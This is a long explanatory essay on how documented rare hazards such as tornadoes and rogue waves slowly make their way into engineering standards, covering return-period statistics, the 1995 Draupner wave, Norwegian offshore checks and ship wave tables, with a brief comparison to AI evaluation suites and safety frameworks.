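# Why documented rare failure modes are slow to enter engineering standards, and what this means for AI evaluation

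## How standards are written and how they handle rare events

An engineering standard, or design code, is a written set of requirements that a design must meet, such as how strong a wind a roof has to resist, how much load a bridge has to carry or how thick the steel of a ship's hull has to be. Engineers revise standards as they learn, often from failures, but the revisions can come very late. Rogue waves at sea, solar storms that upset power grids and footbridges that sway under a crowd were all on record for decades before any standard dealt with them. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about when and how a rare failure seen in a model should become a test or a rule. In engineering, the answer depends a good deal on how standards are written.

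### Who writes standards

Committees write most standards. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the national standards bodies on a technical committee first vote on whether to start work. A proposal needs a simple majority and at least five members that will nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts, and the committee comments on them until it reaches consensus. Every national member of ISO then has three months to vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A final two-month ballot applies the same test, and a draft that fails goes back to the committee. An older ISO planning sheet allows three years for the process, or two on an accelerated track. According to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, the members review each published standard at least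 every five years, and the committee can start a review sooner if it sees a need.

These thresholds favor the existing text. A little over a quarter of the votes can block a new requirement, and an omission stays until someone proposes a fix.

Standards committees can struggle to agree on rare hazards, as happened with the first US rules on tornado loads. ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings, had no chapter on tornadoes until its 2022 edition. *Tornado-Resistant Building Design Premieres in ASCE 7-22*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that the committee of about 50 voting members at first split evenly on whether to add one. Many members saw no sense in routine tornado resistance, because most buildings will never be hit by a tornado, even in the regions that have the most. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards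 and Technology (NIST), the US government laboratory that had studied the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, answered that tornadoes kill more Americans per year than hurricanes and earthquakes combined. The two points are compatible, because a hazard that is unlikely to hit any one building can still kill many people across a country. The committee compromised by accepting the same probability of structural failure from tornadoes as the standard already accepted from other winds, and by limiting the chapter mostly to buildings such as schools and hospitals in the tornado-prone part of the country.

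Ships have a different system, in which classification societies write technical rules and certify that ships meet them. According to *Classification societies* (2022), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the practice began in 1760, when marine insurers at Lloyd's in London formed a committee to assess the ships that owners brought to them for cover. IACS members now class more than 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. A society's staff review the plans of a new ship, attend its construction and then survey it on a five-year cycle. IACS members agree on minimum requirements, but a member can usually declare a reservation if it gives technical reasons, and the rulebooks differ on some hazards. *Design Principles and Criteria* (Astrup, Czujko and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of whipping, the vibration that runs through a hull after a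 wave slams into it. Some societies add a safety factor for it, others offer guidelines or a voluntary notation, and some leave it out of their rules.

### What makes a standard binding

Standards are often formally voluntary. Under the World Trade Organization's definitions, which appear in the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), compliance with a "standard" is optional and compliance with a "technical regulation" is compulsory. In practice, a standard becomes binding when a law, contract, insurer or certifier requires it.

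In the United States, states and cities can adopt the International Building Code, a model text, as law. The code incorporates ASCE 7 by reference, as the International Code Council's *Increased knowledge of tornado risks lead to better building codes* explains. Marc Levitan, who led NIST's work on tornado loads, says in NIST's *Tornadoes Are Deadly. These New Building Codes Will Save Lives* that until a state adopts the model code, it is "just a reference book on a shelf". In Europe, national standards bodies have to implement *Eurocode* (2002), which sets out the European Committee for Standardization's (CEN's) basis of structural design. Builders use it to prove that their works comply with EU law and to write contracts. For ships, a treaty called the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires compliance with the rules of a recognized classification society or an equivalent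 national standard. A ship that loses its class generally also loses its statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

Complying with a standard protects against the hazards it covers, but not necessarily against others. IACS warns that a class certificate attests only that a ship meets the society's rules and does not warrant that the ship is safe. In aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, and that the fault lay in requirements that had missed or misjudged a hazard. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

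### How a rare hazard becomes a number

Designers can do little with a report of a huge wave or a violent wind until someone turns it into a design load, the force or condition that the designer has to assume. The designer checks this load against limit states, which CEN defines as states beyond which a structure no longer fulfils its design criteria. An ultimate limit state is a collapse or a similar structural failure. A serviceability limit state is less severe, such as a floor that sags too far for normal use but is in no danger of falling.

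Safety factors add a margin. Under the Eurocode, the engineer multiplies a characteristic load by a partial factor and divides the part's characteristic strength by another. The characteristic load is one that the real load has only a small, stated probability of exceeding during a chosen period. If a beam has a characteristic load of 100 units and a characteristic strength of 200, factors of 1.5 and 1.25 give a design load of 150 and a design strength of 160, so the beam passes.

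For wind, waves and floods, rarity enters through the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. An event with a return period of T years has a chance of 1/T in any one year, so the chance that a year passes without it is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance that n years pass without it is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one such event in n years is therefore:

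P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

For a structure that stands for 25 years, the chance of at least one 100-year event is P = 1 − 0.99^25 = 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, or about 22%. Over the 30 years of a mortgage it is 26%, which the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives as the figure for homes on a floodplain. Over a century it is 63%.

This is why building standards use return periods much longer than the life of a building. ASCE (2022) sets the return period of the design wind at 300 years for the least critical structures, such as farm buildings, 700 for homes and offices, 1,700 for schools, and 3,000 for hospitals. By the formula, the chance of a stronger wind within 50 years is about 15% for the farm building, 7% for the home, and under 2% for the hospital.

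A safety factor and a return period can express the same margin. For an ordinary building, engineers using ASCE 7 before 2010 started from the 50-year wind and multiplied the resulting pressure by 1.6. With later editions, they start from the 700-year wind and multiply by 1.0. Zhou and Fong (2026) show in *Lost in Load Factors?* that both methods are meant to cover equally rare winds. The insurer FM requires more than the law does. It starts from the 50-year wind but multiplies the pressure by 1.15 and then by 2.0, so its customers' roofs must withstand roughly an 8,800-year wind.

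No weather station has 700 years of records, so statisticians extrapolate the ASCE wind maps from more than 500 stations with at least 15 years of data each. The uncertainty can be large even for more common events, such as the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second for that flood, and changes in land use or climate can shift the estimate. Data alone also cannot settle how rare an event to guard against. The US government chose the 100-year flood for its insurance program in the 1960s because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Committee members can therefore agree that a hazard exists but disagree about its size or how much of it to design for.

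Some hazards are too rare for such statistics. CEN uses a class called accidental actions for short, severe events that are unlikely to strike a given structure during its working life. Wind, snow or impact can fall into this class or the ordinary class, depending on how much data exists. For explosions and impacts, the client and the relevant authority agree on which events the designer has to consider. Nuclear engineers define design basis events, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. These methods don't need a return period, but someone still has to choose which hazards to include.

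### Six stages from report to rule

NIST describes four steps in updating a building code: research, a standard, a model code and local law. These steps start after an institution has decided to study the hazard. A six-stage path also covers what happens before that decision.

| Stage | Where the hazard stands | What moves it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Someone has documented a case | A measurement or record that specialists trust |
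| Believed | Specialists accept that the event is real | A mechanism that accounts for it |
| Explained | Researchers know how it arises | Enough data, or a good enough model, to relate size to frequency |
| Quantified | A committee has a number to argue about | A vote to make the number a requirement |
| Written | The requirement stands in a published standard | A law, contract, insurer or certifier that demands it |
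| Enforced | New designs have to meet it | None: the path ends here |

The order is not strict. CEN allows engineers to set a nominal value from experience when they have no statistics, so a hazard can enter a standard before anyone has properly quantified it. A hazard also reaches the same stage at different times in different places, as the uneven treatment of whipping shows.

For a long time, engineers had no usable number to design for when it came to tornadoes. The United States had more than 60 years of tornado records, but in 2011 engineers still rarely designed buildings to withstand them. After the Joplin tornado that year, NIST and its partners tested model houses in wind tunnels and drew maps of tornado wind speeds that account for a building's size, since a larger building is more likely to be hit. For a new hospital of one million square feet in Dallas, Texas, the method gives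 a tornado speed of 124 miles per hour, compared with 117 for ordinary wind. Although these speeds are close, the load on some parts of a building can double or more, because pressure rises with the square of speed and tornado winds also pull roofs upward.

### How to measure the delay

The delay is the time from the first documented case of a failure to a requirement that deals with it. Both ends leave room for choice. Counting from the Joplin tornado of May 22, 2011, the dates that NIST and ENR give allow at least four answers:

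| End date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The model building code began to require storm shelters for certain buildings, such as schools, in tornado-prone areas | About 4 years |
| December 2021 | ASCE published the chapter on tornado loads | 10.5 years |
| December 2023 | Florida became the first state to enforce it | 12.5 years |
| About 2029 to 2034 | Most places will have adopted the 2024 model code, if they take the usual five to ten years | 18 to 23 years |

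The choice of start date matters even more. Many tornadoes had wrecked buildings before Joplin, and counting from the start of the records behind NIST's maps would make each of these delays longer than half a century. It is also debatable whether the new loads address the failure. They cover tornadoes only up to grade 2 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from 0 to 5, and the Joplin tornado was a 5. They also apply only to new buildings, so an older hospital does not have to be upgraded.

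Medical researchers have run into the same difficulty. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long research takes to reach patients. Three well-known estimates all came to 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. One of them added up results from separate studies, including a step that took 6 to 13 years, so its total actually ranges from 17 to 23 years. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, based their own case studies on markers with unambiguous dates in generally available information. A delay in engineering likewise means little unless its start and end dates are both given. Some delay is justified. Hanney and colleagues point out that testing for safety takes time. A committee that adds a number to a standard too quickly may also choose the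 wrong one.

### The counterparts in AI

AI developers have rough equivalents of these instruments. An evaluation suite is the set of tests a developer runs on a model before or after release. It can include regression tests, which the developer builds from past failures and reruns on each new version. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. Binding law can require any of these or set its own limits. An engineer may add a regression test in an afternoon, a company can revise its framework as soon as its leadership approves new text, and a legislature may need years to amend a law. But a regression test is also easy to drop, and it doesn't bind other developers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing design basis events from nuclear engineering to bound the situations an AI system might face,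 but they warn that these situations vary along many dimensions and that an adequate list may be hard to draw up.

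## When reports are not believed: rogue waves up to 1995

Oceanographers describe a sea state by its significant wave height (Hs), the average height of the highest third of its waves. They often call a wave a rogue wave if its height from trough to crest is more than twice Hs, or if its crest rises more than 1.25 Hs above the still water level. Histories of rogue waves often begin with a French report from 1826, and most date the proof that these waves exist to an instrument reading on January 1, 1995. By those dates, it took 169 years for people to believe the reports.

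### Reports without measurements

In 1826, the naval officer Jules Dumont d'Urville reported storm waves of at least 80 to 100 feet (24 to 30 meters) from his ship, the *Astrolabe*. In the usual account, repeated in APS News' *Confirmation of the Existence of Rogue Waves* (2018), three witnesses backed him, but François Arago, a future head of the French government, publicly ridiculed him.

Arago, an astronomer who wrote instructions for the French Academy of Sciences' scientific voyages, had a better argument than the story suggests. In *Œuvres de François Arago*, he pointed out that equally trustworthy sailors had put the highest storm waves at anything from 5 to 33 meters. He wanted measurements instead of estimates, and in 1835 he explained to the officers of the *Bonite* how to make them. An observer climbs the mast until, with the ship at the bottom of a trough, his eye is level with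 the crests on either side. The height of his eye above the waterline is then the height of the wave.

Arago misinterpreted the results. The highest wave that the frigate *Vénus* met on a long voyage in the late 1830s was 7.5 meters, and he announced that the supposed 33-meter waves were only 6 to 8 meters high. But he also recorded that an officer measured waves of 13 to 15 meters in a storm near the Azores in 1841. A few careful voyages can establish the size of ordinary storm waves, but they will probably miss a rare one.

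Modern retellings often add that scientists of the time thought no wave could exceed 30 feet. Dunning (2022), in *Hunting the Elusive Rogue Wave*, looked for the origin of this claim and found only modern authors who give no source. Arago's figure of 15 meters is 49 feet, so he at least did not hold this view.

Reports from the twentieth century are more detailed. In 1933, officers of the US Navy ship *Ramapo* calculated that one wave was 112 feet (34 meters) high. In December 1942, the liner *Queen Mary*, full of American troops, rolled 52 degrees when a wave of about 92 feet hit its side. In August 1968, a wave off Durban passed unbroken over a part of the tanker *Esso Lancashire* about 60 feet high, according to the ship's log, which Futility Closet's *Freak Waves* (2013) reprints.

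Scientists had reasons to be careful with these accounts. People on a rolling ship have no fixed horizontal line to judge a wave against, and even an accurate height doesn't show that a wave was a rogue, since a 34-meter wave is unremarkable if Hs is 20 meters. A report from the French naval ship *Jeanne d'Arc* is more useful because it includes the surrounding sea. According to anciensmeteos.info (2018), its officers met three waves of 15 to 20 meters in February 1963, in seas of 7 to 8 meters, so these waves were roughly two to three times as high as those around them. Sverre Haver, an engineer at the Norwegian oil company Statoil, suspects that many reports came from observers who didn't realize how high the waves in an ordinary storm can be. He notes in *Design of offshore structures* that merchant ships were often designed for a wave with a 5% chance of occurring in any year, which a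 ship can well meet during its life.

The worst encounters may have left no survivors to report them. Some ships disappeared without a distress call, so nobody could establish what sank them. Yet in *Rogue Waves 2000*, the proceedings of a workshop held five years after the 1995 measurement, Olagnon and Athanassoulis called ship losses and platform damage "clear evidence" that rogue waves exist. Much of that evidence was decades old, but a good measurement had made it easier to accept.

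### What the statistics allowed

Dunning argues that twentieth-century oceanographers never doubted that rogue waves existed. In 1952 the mathematician Michael Longuet-Higgins published equations for the highest wave to expect in a given time. In 1964 the oceanographer Laurence Draper explained in an article on "freak" waves how waves travelling at different speeds can catch up with one another and briefly combine into a very high one. These papers do show that the theory of the time allowed for very high waves, but it greatly underestimated how often very high crests occur.

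Linear theory treats the sea surface as the sum of many small waves that pass through one another without interacting. If the small waves are independent, the surface level at any point follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of Hs/4. If they also have similar periods, the chance that a crest rises above a height c is exp(−c²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Putting Hs/4 in place of σ gives:

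P(crest above c) = exp(−8(c/Hs)^2)

In this theory a trough is as deep as a crest is high, so the height h of the whole wave is 2c, and therefore:

P(height above h) = exp(−2(h/Hs)^2)

A wave of twice Hs has a probability of exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. At sea, 3,000 waves may pass in several hours, so the linear theory does not rule out rogue waves. A crest of 1.25 Hs is much rarer, at exp(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a slightly higher crest can look practically impossible.

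### The Draupner wave

The wave of January 1, 1995 passed under Draupner E, an unmanned gas platform in the Norwegian part of the North Sea. It was the first large platform of its kind to stand on steel buckets sunk into the seabed rather than on piles. Engineers wanted to see how the new foundation would hold up in its first winter, so they fitted the platform with sensors, including a laser that pointed down at the water.

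The Draupner wave could easily have been missed. Haver writes in *A Possible Freak Wave Event Measured at the Draupner Jacket* that the measurement system recorded only 20 minutes of each hour. On the manned platform next door, work on deck had stopped at 15:00 because of the wind, and as far as he knows, nobody there took particular notice of the wave.

In the record from about 15:20, Hs was 11.9 meters. *What conditions led to the Draupner freak wave?* (Bidlot, Cavaleri and colleagues, 2016) gives the big wave a height of 25.6 meters and a crest of 18.5 meters. The height is 2.15 times Hs, for which the formula gives a probability of exp(−2 × 2.15²), or about 1 in 10,000. The crest is 1.55 times Hs, for which the probability is about 4 in a billion.

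These probabilities, P, are for a single wave. Haver counts about 180 crests in the record, so the chance of at least one such wave in 20 minutes is 1 − (1 − P)^180. He also gives a figure from the second-order model, the most advanced one in routine engineering use when he wrote. It corrects linear theory to account for the higher, sharper crests and shallower, flatter troughs of real waves.

| Event and model | Chance for one wave | Chance in a 20-minute record |
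|---|---|---|
| Height of 25.6 m, linear | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Crest of 18.5 m, linear | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Crest of 18.5 m, second-order (Haver) | about 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The height was unusual but not shocking, since Haver put the 100-year wave for the area at about 27 meters. But he was surprised to find such a high wave, and especially such a high crest, in a 12-meter sea. Under the linear formula, a crest like this would appear about once in 50 years of uninterrupted storm.

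At first the engineers did not believe the reading. Per Sparrevik, who works on underwater instruments at the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, which checked the data, recalls in the institute's *Proof* that "we were convinced it had to be a technological error". Their reaction was sensible under the linear theory. Suppose a laser produces one false spike of this size per million waves (an invented rate). A false spike would then be 250 times as likely as a real crest of that size. With Haver's second-order figure it would be only about twice as likely, and an engineer would have good reason to check further.

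Other instruments confirmed that the wave was real. They did not depend on the laser, so a fault in the laser could not explain what they recorded. Pressure gauges in the buckets registered a strong upward pull on the side facing the wave and a downward push on the far side. Accelerometers showed a sudden movement, powerful at deck level and moderate at the base. Haver adds that the loads confirm a big wave but were less extreme than the height of the crest would suggest.

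The damage is weaker evidence because accounts of it differ. Scientific American's *Dangerous Rogue Waves Aren't Random* describes a wall of water that threw massive equipment across the deck and warped steel supports. Specialists report much less damage. Adcock and Taylor, in *The directional spreading of the Draupner wave and sea-state*, mention only minor damage to equipment below the main deck, and Haver says the wave may have touched a temporary deck but there was no massive impact.

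### Counting rogue waves

Sensors at the Gorm field, in the Danish North Sea, recorded a rogue wave as early as 1984, before the one at Draupner. *Non-Gaussian extreme waves in the Central North Sea* (1997) covers more than 12 years of Gorm records and lists over 400 candidate rogue waves, with waves far steeper than the usual statistics predict.

Many other records no longer exist. *Field Measurements of Rogue Water Waves* (Christou and Ewans, 2014) reports that operators used to save only summary figures such as Hs, because storage was expensive, and often deleted rogue waves as instrument errors. One of the study's own automatic checks flags any crest higher than five standard deviations. Since Hs is four standard deviations, that limit is exactly 1.25 Hs, the usual threshold for a rogue crest. Applied strictly, such a check removes every rogue crest, and the remaining data then seem to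 show that none occurred. Christou and Ewans switched the check off for records with a possible rogue wave and inspected those waves by eye, which they admit is subjective.

Their database holds 122 million waves from 33 sites, mostly in the North Sea, and 3,649 qualify as rogue. That is about 1 in 33,000, far fewer than the 1 in 3,000 that the linear formula predicts for height alone, partly because real seas mix long and short waves, which usually makes the trough beside a high crest shallower than the formula assumes. Linear theory therefore overestimates how often rogue heights occur and underestimates how often rogue crests do, so a count can look high or low depending on the definition of a rogue wave.

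Christou and Ewans warn that buoys tend to underestimate crests, because a steep wave can drag a buoy through the crest or let it slip around the side. Buoys still record some extreme waves. In November 2020, one off British Columbia recorded a 58-foot wave that, according to *Most extreme 'rogue wave' recorded in the Pacific Ocean*, statisticians would expect once in 1,300 years.

Satellites cover far more ocean, but their results are harder to compare. Dunning cites an average of about ten rogue waves on the world's oceans at any moment. This figure makes sense only if it counts waves that are also very large in absolute terms, because many more waves exceed twice Hs. Even if each wave took up a square kilometer, the oceans would hold about 360 million waves at once, and at the rate from the platforms, more than 10,000 of them would be rogue. Haver notes that the highest wave anywhere in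 a wide area will often pass the rogue threshold even under linear theory, so a survey from space should find more rogue waves than a sensor at one point. Satellite records can also describe whole sea states. The roughly 20 meters that AVISO (2025) reports for a storm named Eddie appears to be such a figure, and it gives little information about single rogue waves.

Since Draupner, researchers have mostly raised their estimates of how often rogue waves occur. Mark Donelan of the University of Miami studied the Andrea wave, which passed the Ekofisk platforms in the North Sea in 2007, and concluded that rogue waves are less rare than scientists had thought, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rogue Waves More Common than Previously Thought*. His calculations also point to an upper limit. gCaptain's *UM Rosenstiel scientist and colleague's findings are critical for safe operations* reports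 that the Andrea crest would have broken at about 1.7 times Hs, not far above the Draupner crest's 1.55.

### What causes them

The simplest explanation is linear focusing, which Draper described in 1964. Waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, so many crests occasionally arrive at one place together. Second-order effects then make the combined crest even higher. Christou and Ewans favor this explanation. In their data, rogue waves did not depend on sea-state measures such as steepness, which fits rare coincidences in an ordinary sea better than a process that needs special conditions.

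A July 2025 study strengthens the case. Francesco Fedele, a co-author, writes in Live Science's *'Rogue waves' can be 65 feet tall, but they aren't 'freak occurrences'* that the team analyzed nearly 27,500 half-hour laser records made at Ekofisk between 2003 and 2020. They attribute the rogue waves there to focusing plus the natural asymmetry of waves, which, according to Nautilus, adds 15 to 20% to their size. That increase helps a lot to explain Draupner. If asymmetry made the crest 15 to 20% higher than focusing alone would have, linear theory has to account for only 15.4 to 16.1 of the 18.5 meters. The chance of a crest that high in a 20-minute record is between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 4,000. This is close to Haver's figure, and the upper end is several hundred times the linear estimate for the full crest.

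The main rival explanation is modulational instability. In a regular train of waves, a slight unevenness can grow until one wave draws energy from its neighbors and becomes much taller than they are. Haver favored this explanation for the Draupner wave, and researchers have produced the effect in wave tanks. *Extreme (Rogue) Waves* (2026), a review of rogue waves in water and other media, cites studies in which the instability makes extreme waves more common, especially when the waves are steep and similar in frequency. The instability also needs fairly deep water and waves that travel in nearly the same direction. Storm seas usually spread in many directions, and Fedele told Georgia Tech, his university, that the theory is accurate mainly for waves in channels. His team found no sign of the instability at Ekofisk, but that is a single site in the North Sea, so the result does not rule it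 out in long, narrow swells elsewhere.

Crossing seas, in which two wave systems meet at an angle, may have played a part at Draupner. Haver saw two systems in the measured record. However, *Extreme waves in crossing sea states* (2018) uses a computer reconstruction of the day's weather that shows only one, so the researchers had to add a second artificially to study the effect. Christou and Ewans cite other simulations in which crossing seas raised crests only slightly. *On the possibility of seismic rogue waves in very soft soils* (2020) summarizes a 2019 attempt by McAllister and colleagues to recreate the Draupner wave in a circular tank. Such an experiment can show that a mechanism can produce a wave of this shape, but not that it did so that day.

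Off the east coast of South Africa, where the *Esso Lancashire* met its wave, swell from the Southern Ocean runs into the strong Agulhas Current and becomes steeper. Haver accepts this as a cause of ship damage there but rejects it for Draupner, because a current would have made the sea rougher in general, and only 2 of the about 180 crests in the Draupner record stood out.

Haver's practical question is whether a rogue wave is a very rare member of the ordinary wave population or a typical member of a separate, rare one. Engineers can calculate the probability of a rare ordinary wave from the sea state with existing models. A separate population would need its own probability, and designers would have to allow for it if it raised the wave heights expected once in 100 or 10,000 years. The North Sea evidence now favors the view that rogue waves belong to the ordinary population.

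## When a hazard is accepted but not agreed on as a number: rogue waves in design rules

About ten years after the Draupner measurement, Haver observed that specialists agreed unexpectedly severe waves occur but still disagreed about what causes them and which ones to call rogue. Norwegian regulators set a design load for offshore platforms without settling what a rogue wave is. For ships, classification societies, shipowners and auditors were still arguing about the wave data in 2026.

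### When a rogue wave calls for a new rule

Whether designers need a new rule depends on Haver's question of whether rogue waves are rare ordinary waves or a separate population. If they are rare ordinary waves, the crest statistics that engineers already use include them, so designing for the crest with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year allows for them at their true frequency. A still higher wave may damage the structure, but the rules already accept that small risk. If a separate process produces additional high crests, the usual statistics leave them out. The crest that engineers call the 10,000-year crest might then occur every 1,000 years (an invented figure), and the rules would have to require designing for a higher one.

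Researchers can't count rogue waves as a separate population until they agree on which waves belong to it. The usual thresholds don't settle this, because some ordinary waves exceed them too, and more do so in a whole storm than in 20 minutes. Haver proposed calling a wave rogue only if it is an outlier from the second-order model. This definition suits designers because it picks out the waves their calculations miss, but a wave can stop being rogue when someone improves the model.

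To show what a rule would need, Haver wrote the highest crest in three hours as:

C = C₀(1 + KΛ)

Here C₀ is the highest crest under the ordinary statistics, K is 1 if the sea can produce a rogue wave during the three-hour period and 0 otherwise, and Λ is the fraction that the rogue wave adds. Nobody had reliable figures for K or Λ, so Haver tried several guesses on a typical steel platform in a 10,000-year storm. His design value was the load that 95% of such three-hour periods stay below. If rogue conditions arise in 1 period out of 200, they barely change that value. At 1 in 20 they could matter, and at about 1 in 5 they matter a lot.

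Based on two to three decades of wave records, Haver thought the chance was unlikely to be above 1%, and he concluded that rogue waves were probably not a problem for platform design. But the records come from milder seas than a 10,000-year storm, so he had to assume that rogue waves do not become more frequent as the sea gets rougher. He doubted that more data would settle this. The later Ekofisk study also favors ordinary waves, but its 18 years of records from one field can't test the assumption either. The dispute over definitions held back a rogue-wave rule because nobody could count the waves it would cover, but Haver's estimate also gave engineers a reason not to want one.

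The wave crest at the Draupner platform was well above the 100-year crest for the site, yet the total load on the platform was less than half of what the engineers had designed for. Haver warned that the load might not stay that low if a wave struck the deck.

### Norway's two checks

Platforms in Norwegian waters have to pass two checks against waves. The chances over 25 years in this table follow from the return-period formula.

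| | Ultimate limit state | Accidental limit state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wave load in any year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such load in 25 years | 22% | 0.25% |
| Usual safety factor on the load | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Acceptable result | The structure carries the load with a margin | Local damage at most |

The accidental limit state grew out of a disaster that began with a fatigue crack rather than an extreme wave. In March 1980, the floating platform *Alexander L. Kielland* lost a leg and capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. According to *Shall NORSOK N-003 and NORSOK N-006 be updated* (Lian, Haver and colleagues, 2022), the accident created enough momentum for a long-overdue requirement that small damage must not grow into a total loss. At first, designers assumed damage with an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 and showed that the damaged platform could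 survive a 100-year storm. Regulators later extended the check to 10,000-year waves acting on an undamaged platform.

Two other developments pushed them in that direction. In 1984, engineers discovered that platforms in the Ekofisk area were sinking with the seabed. This brought the decks closer to the water, and operators had to jack them up. In the Gulf of Mexico, hurricanes drove waves into platform decks. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's 1994 regulations required that a 10,000-year wave cause no major damage, so Norway had a rule for extremely rare waves before the Draupner measurement convinced specialists.

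The ordinary check can miss some dangers because it uses only the 100-year load, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.3. Haver calls a load well-behaved if it rises smoothly as waves become rarer, so that this factor gives enough protection. A badly behaved load jumps somewhere between the 100-year and the 10,000-year event, typically because a wave crest reaches the deck, which presents a large area to the water.

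Haver's example platform shows how large the jump in load can be. A crest of c meters puts a load of 0.0228 × c^2.4251 meganewtons (MN) on the supporting frame. Once the crest rises above the deck, the load on the frame stops growing, but every further meter adds 16 MN on the deck. Haver assumes the platform fails at 45 MN. The 100-year crest is 17.1 meters and the 10,000-year crest is 22.0 meters. He puts the deck at 23 meters, above both. In the early years of North Sea oil, designers typically left only 1.5 meters above the 50- or 100-year crest, which would put this deck at 18.6 meters if they used the 100-year crest.

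| Deck height | Load from the 100-year crest | Load from the 10,000-year crest |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 22 MN | 41 MN |
| 18.6 m | 22 MN | 82 MN |

The ultimate limit state gives the same result for both decks because the 100-year crest passes under them. Only the accidental limit state shows that the lower platform would fail.

Even if no wave reaches the deck, the factor of 1.3 protects some platforms less than others. Lian and colleagues give an example in which the 10,000-year wave is 1.3 times as high as the 100-year wave. If the load is proportional to wave height, as they assume for a massive concrete platform, the factor exactly covers the difference. On a steel frame, the load can grow with the height raised to a power of 2 to 2.5, so the 10,000-year wave can produce 1.7 to 1.9 times the load of the 100-year wave.

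Haver reported that few regulators outside Norway used the 10,000-year check for waves. The international offshore industry was reluctant to adopt it because nobody can predict such rare loads precisely. He answered that the uncertainty does not disappear when a designer skips the check. This is a good reason to do the check, but it does not make the result reliable. With a safety factor of 1.0, the calculation has no built-in margin for error in the estimated wave. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to compensate with conservative assumptions, and that safety can therefore vary from case to case.

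### Ten percent on the crest

NORSOK N-003:2017, the Norwegian oil industry's current standard for these loads, requires a gap between the 100-year crest and the deck. For new platforms, it also recommends a gap between the 10,000-year crest and the deck. A platform without that second gap has to withstand the impact of the 10,000-year wave on its deck.

Engineers estimate the crest height with a formula that George Forristall published in 2000, based on simulations of second-order waves, and then add 10%. Part of the addition covers effects beyond the second-order model, which Haver had earlier put at about 5% of the crest height. The rest allows for the size of the platform, since the highest crest anywhere under a deck is usually higher than the highest at a single point. The addition therefore covers some of the crests that the model underestimates, regardless of whether they are classed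 as rogue waves.

In Haver's example, adding 10% raises the 10,000-year crest from 22.0 to 24.2 meters. The wave would then strike the deck at 23 meters, and the total load would rise from 41 to 65 MN, above the 45 MN at which the platform fails. Specialists argue over a few percent because a difference that small can decide whether a platform passes.

They did so again after LOADS, a joint industry research project on extreme waves and the loads they cause. Guidance based on the project, published in November 2020, called for crest estimates that include both wave breaking and effects beyond the second-order model. Norway's standards body asked five experts, including Haver, whether the Norwegian standards had to change. In March 2022, the experts found "no immediate need for updates" on the crest formula and most other points.

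The committee thought the 10% allowance reasonable, although it may be too high in very steep seas and slightly too low in some cases where both of the effects it covers are strong. It found the new crest model promising but wanted more work on how breaking limits a crest. It also saw large differences between two methods for calculating the force of a wave on a deck, and preferred to keep relying on physical model tests. For the next revision, it suggested separating the allowances for platform size and wave shape.

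These are sensible reasons to wait, since a committee that adds an immature method to a standard may later have to remove it. But the committee disclosed that three of its five members had helped write N-003, and a panel without that history might have judged the same evidence differently.

Researchers have tried to improve the estimate of the 10,000-year wave. Offshore Consulting Group's *A 12000 year simulation of waves and winds* (2026) describes a project that used climate models to generate thousands of years of storms under present conditions, including one run of 12,000 years. In the central North Sea, the resulting Hs agreed with the group's best estimate from historical data. The simulations reduce but don't eliminate the need to extrapolate from a few decades of data, because a 12,000-year run contains, on average, only 1.2 events as rare as the accidental limit state requires,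 and the climate models may have errors.

Independent consultants usually supply their best estimate of a 10,000-year value, but Offshore Consulting Group also disagrees with this practice. It argues that a decision about risk should use an average over all the plausible values, so that uncertainty about the wave changes the design value. Lian and colleagues accept that the Norwegian standards need better guidance on this point, especially for the accidental limit state.

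If an existing platform no longer meets the checks, its operator has to shut it down and evacuate the crew when a severe storm is forecast. Ships can avoid storms, and much of the dispute over their design rules is about how much designers should rely on that.

### The wave table behind ship rules

Many rules for ship hulls draw on IACS Recommendation 34, a table of how often each combination of significant wave height (Hs) and wave period occurs in the North Atlantic. Engineers calculate the forces on a hull in each of these sea states and combine them into design loads. Because the North Atlantic has some of the roughest seas on any trade route, a ship that is strong enough for it should be strong enough elsewhere.

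IACS's *Standard Wave Data* (2022) applies to seagoing ships at least 90 meters long. It assumes a 25-year design life and sets the extreme wave load at a 25-year return period. By the return-period formula, a ship has a 64% chance of meeting at least one such load over those 25 years, compared with 22% for the 100-year load on a platform. Ship rules add safety margins to this load, so the 64% is not the chance of failure. Still, Haver notes that ship designers usually do not consider waves as rare as those in Norway's accidental limit state.

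The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, audits whether class rules for oil tankers and bulk carriers meet its goals. In 2015, its auditors found that the wave table relied on old statistics. IACS had last revised the table in 2000 or 2001, and the auditors saw no evidence that it had monitored the data since. They pointed to modern data that showed rougher weather and listed rogue waves and climate change among their concerns.

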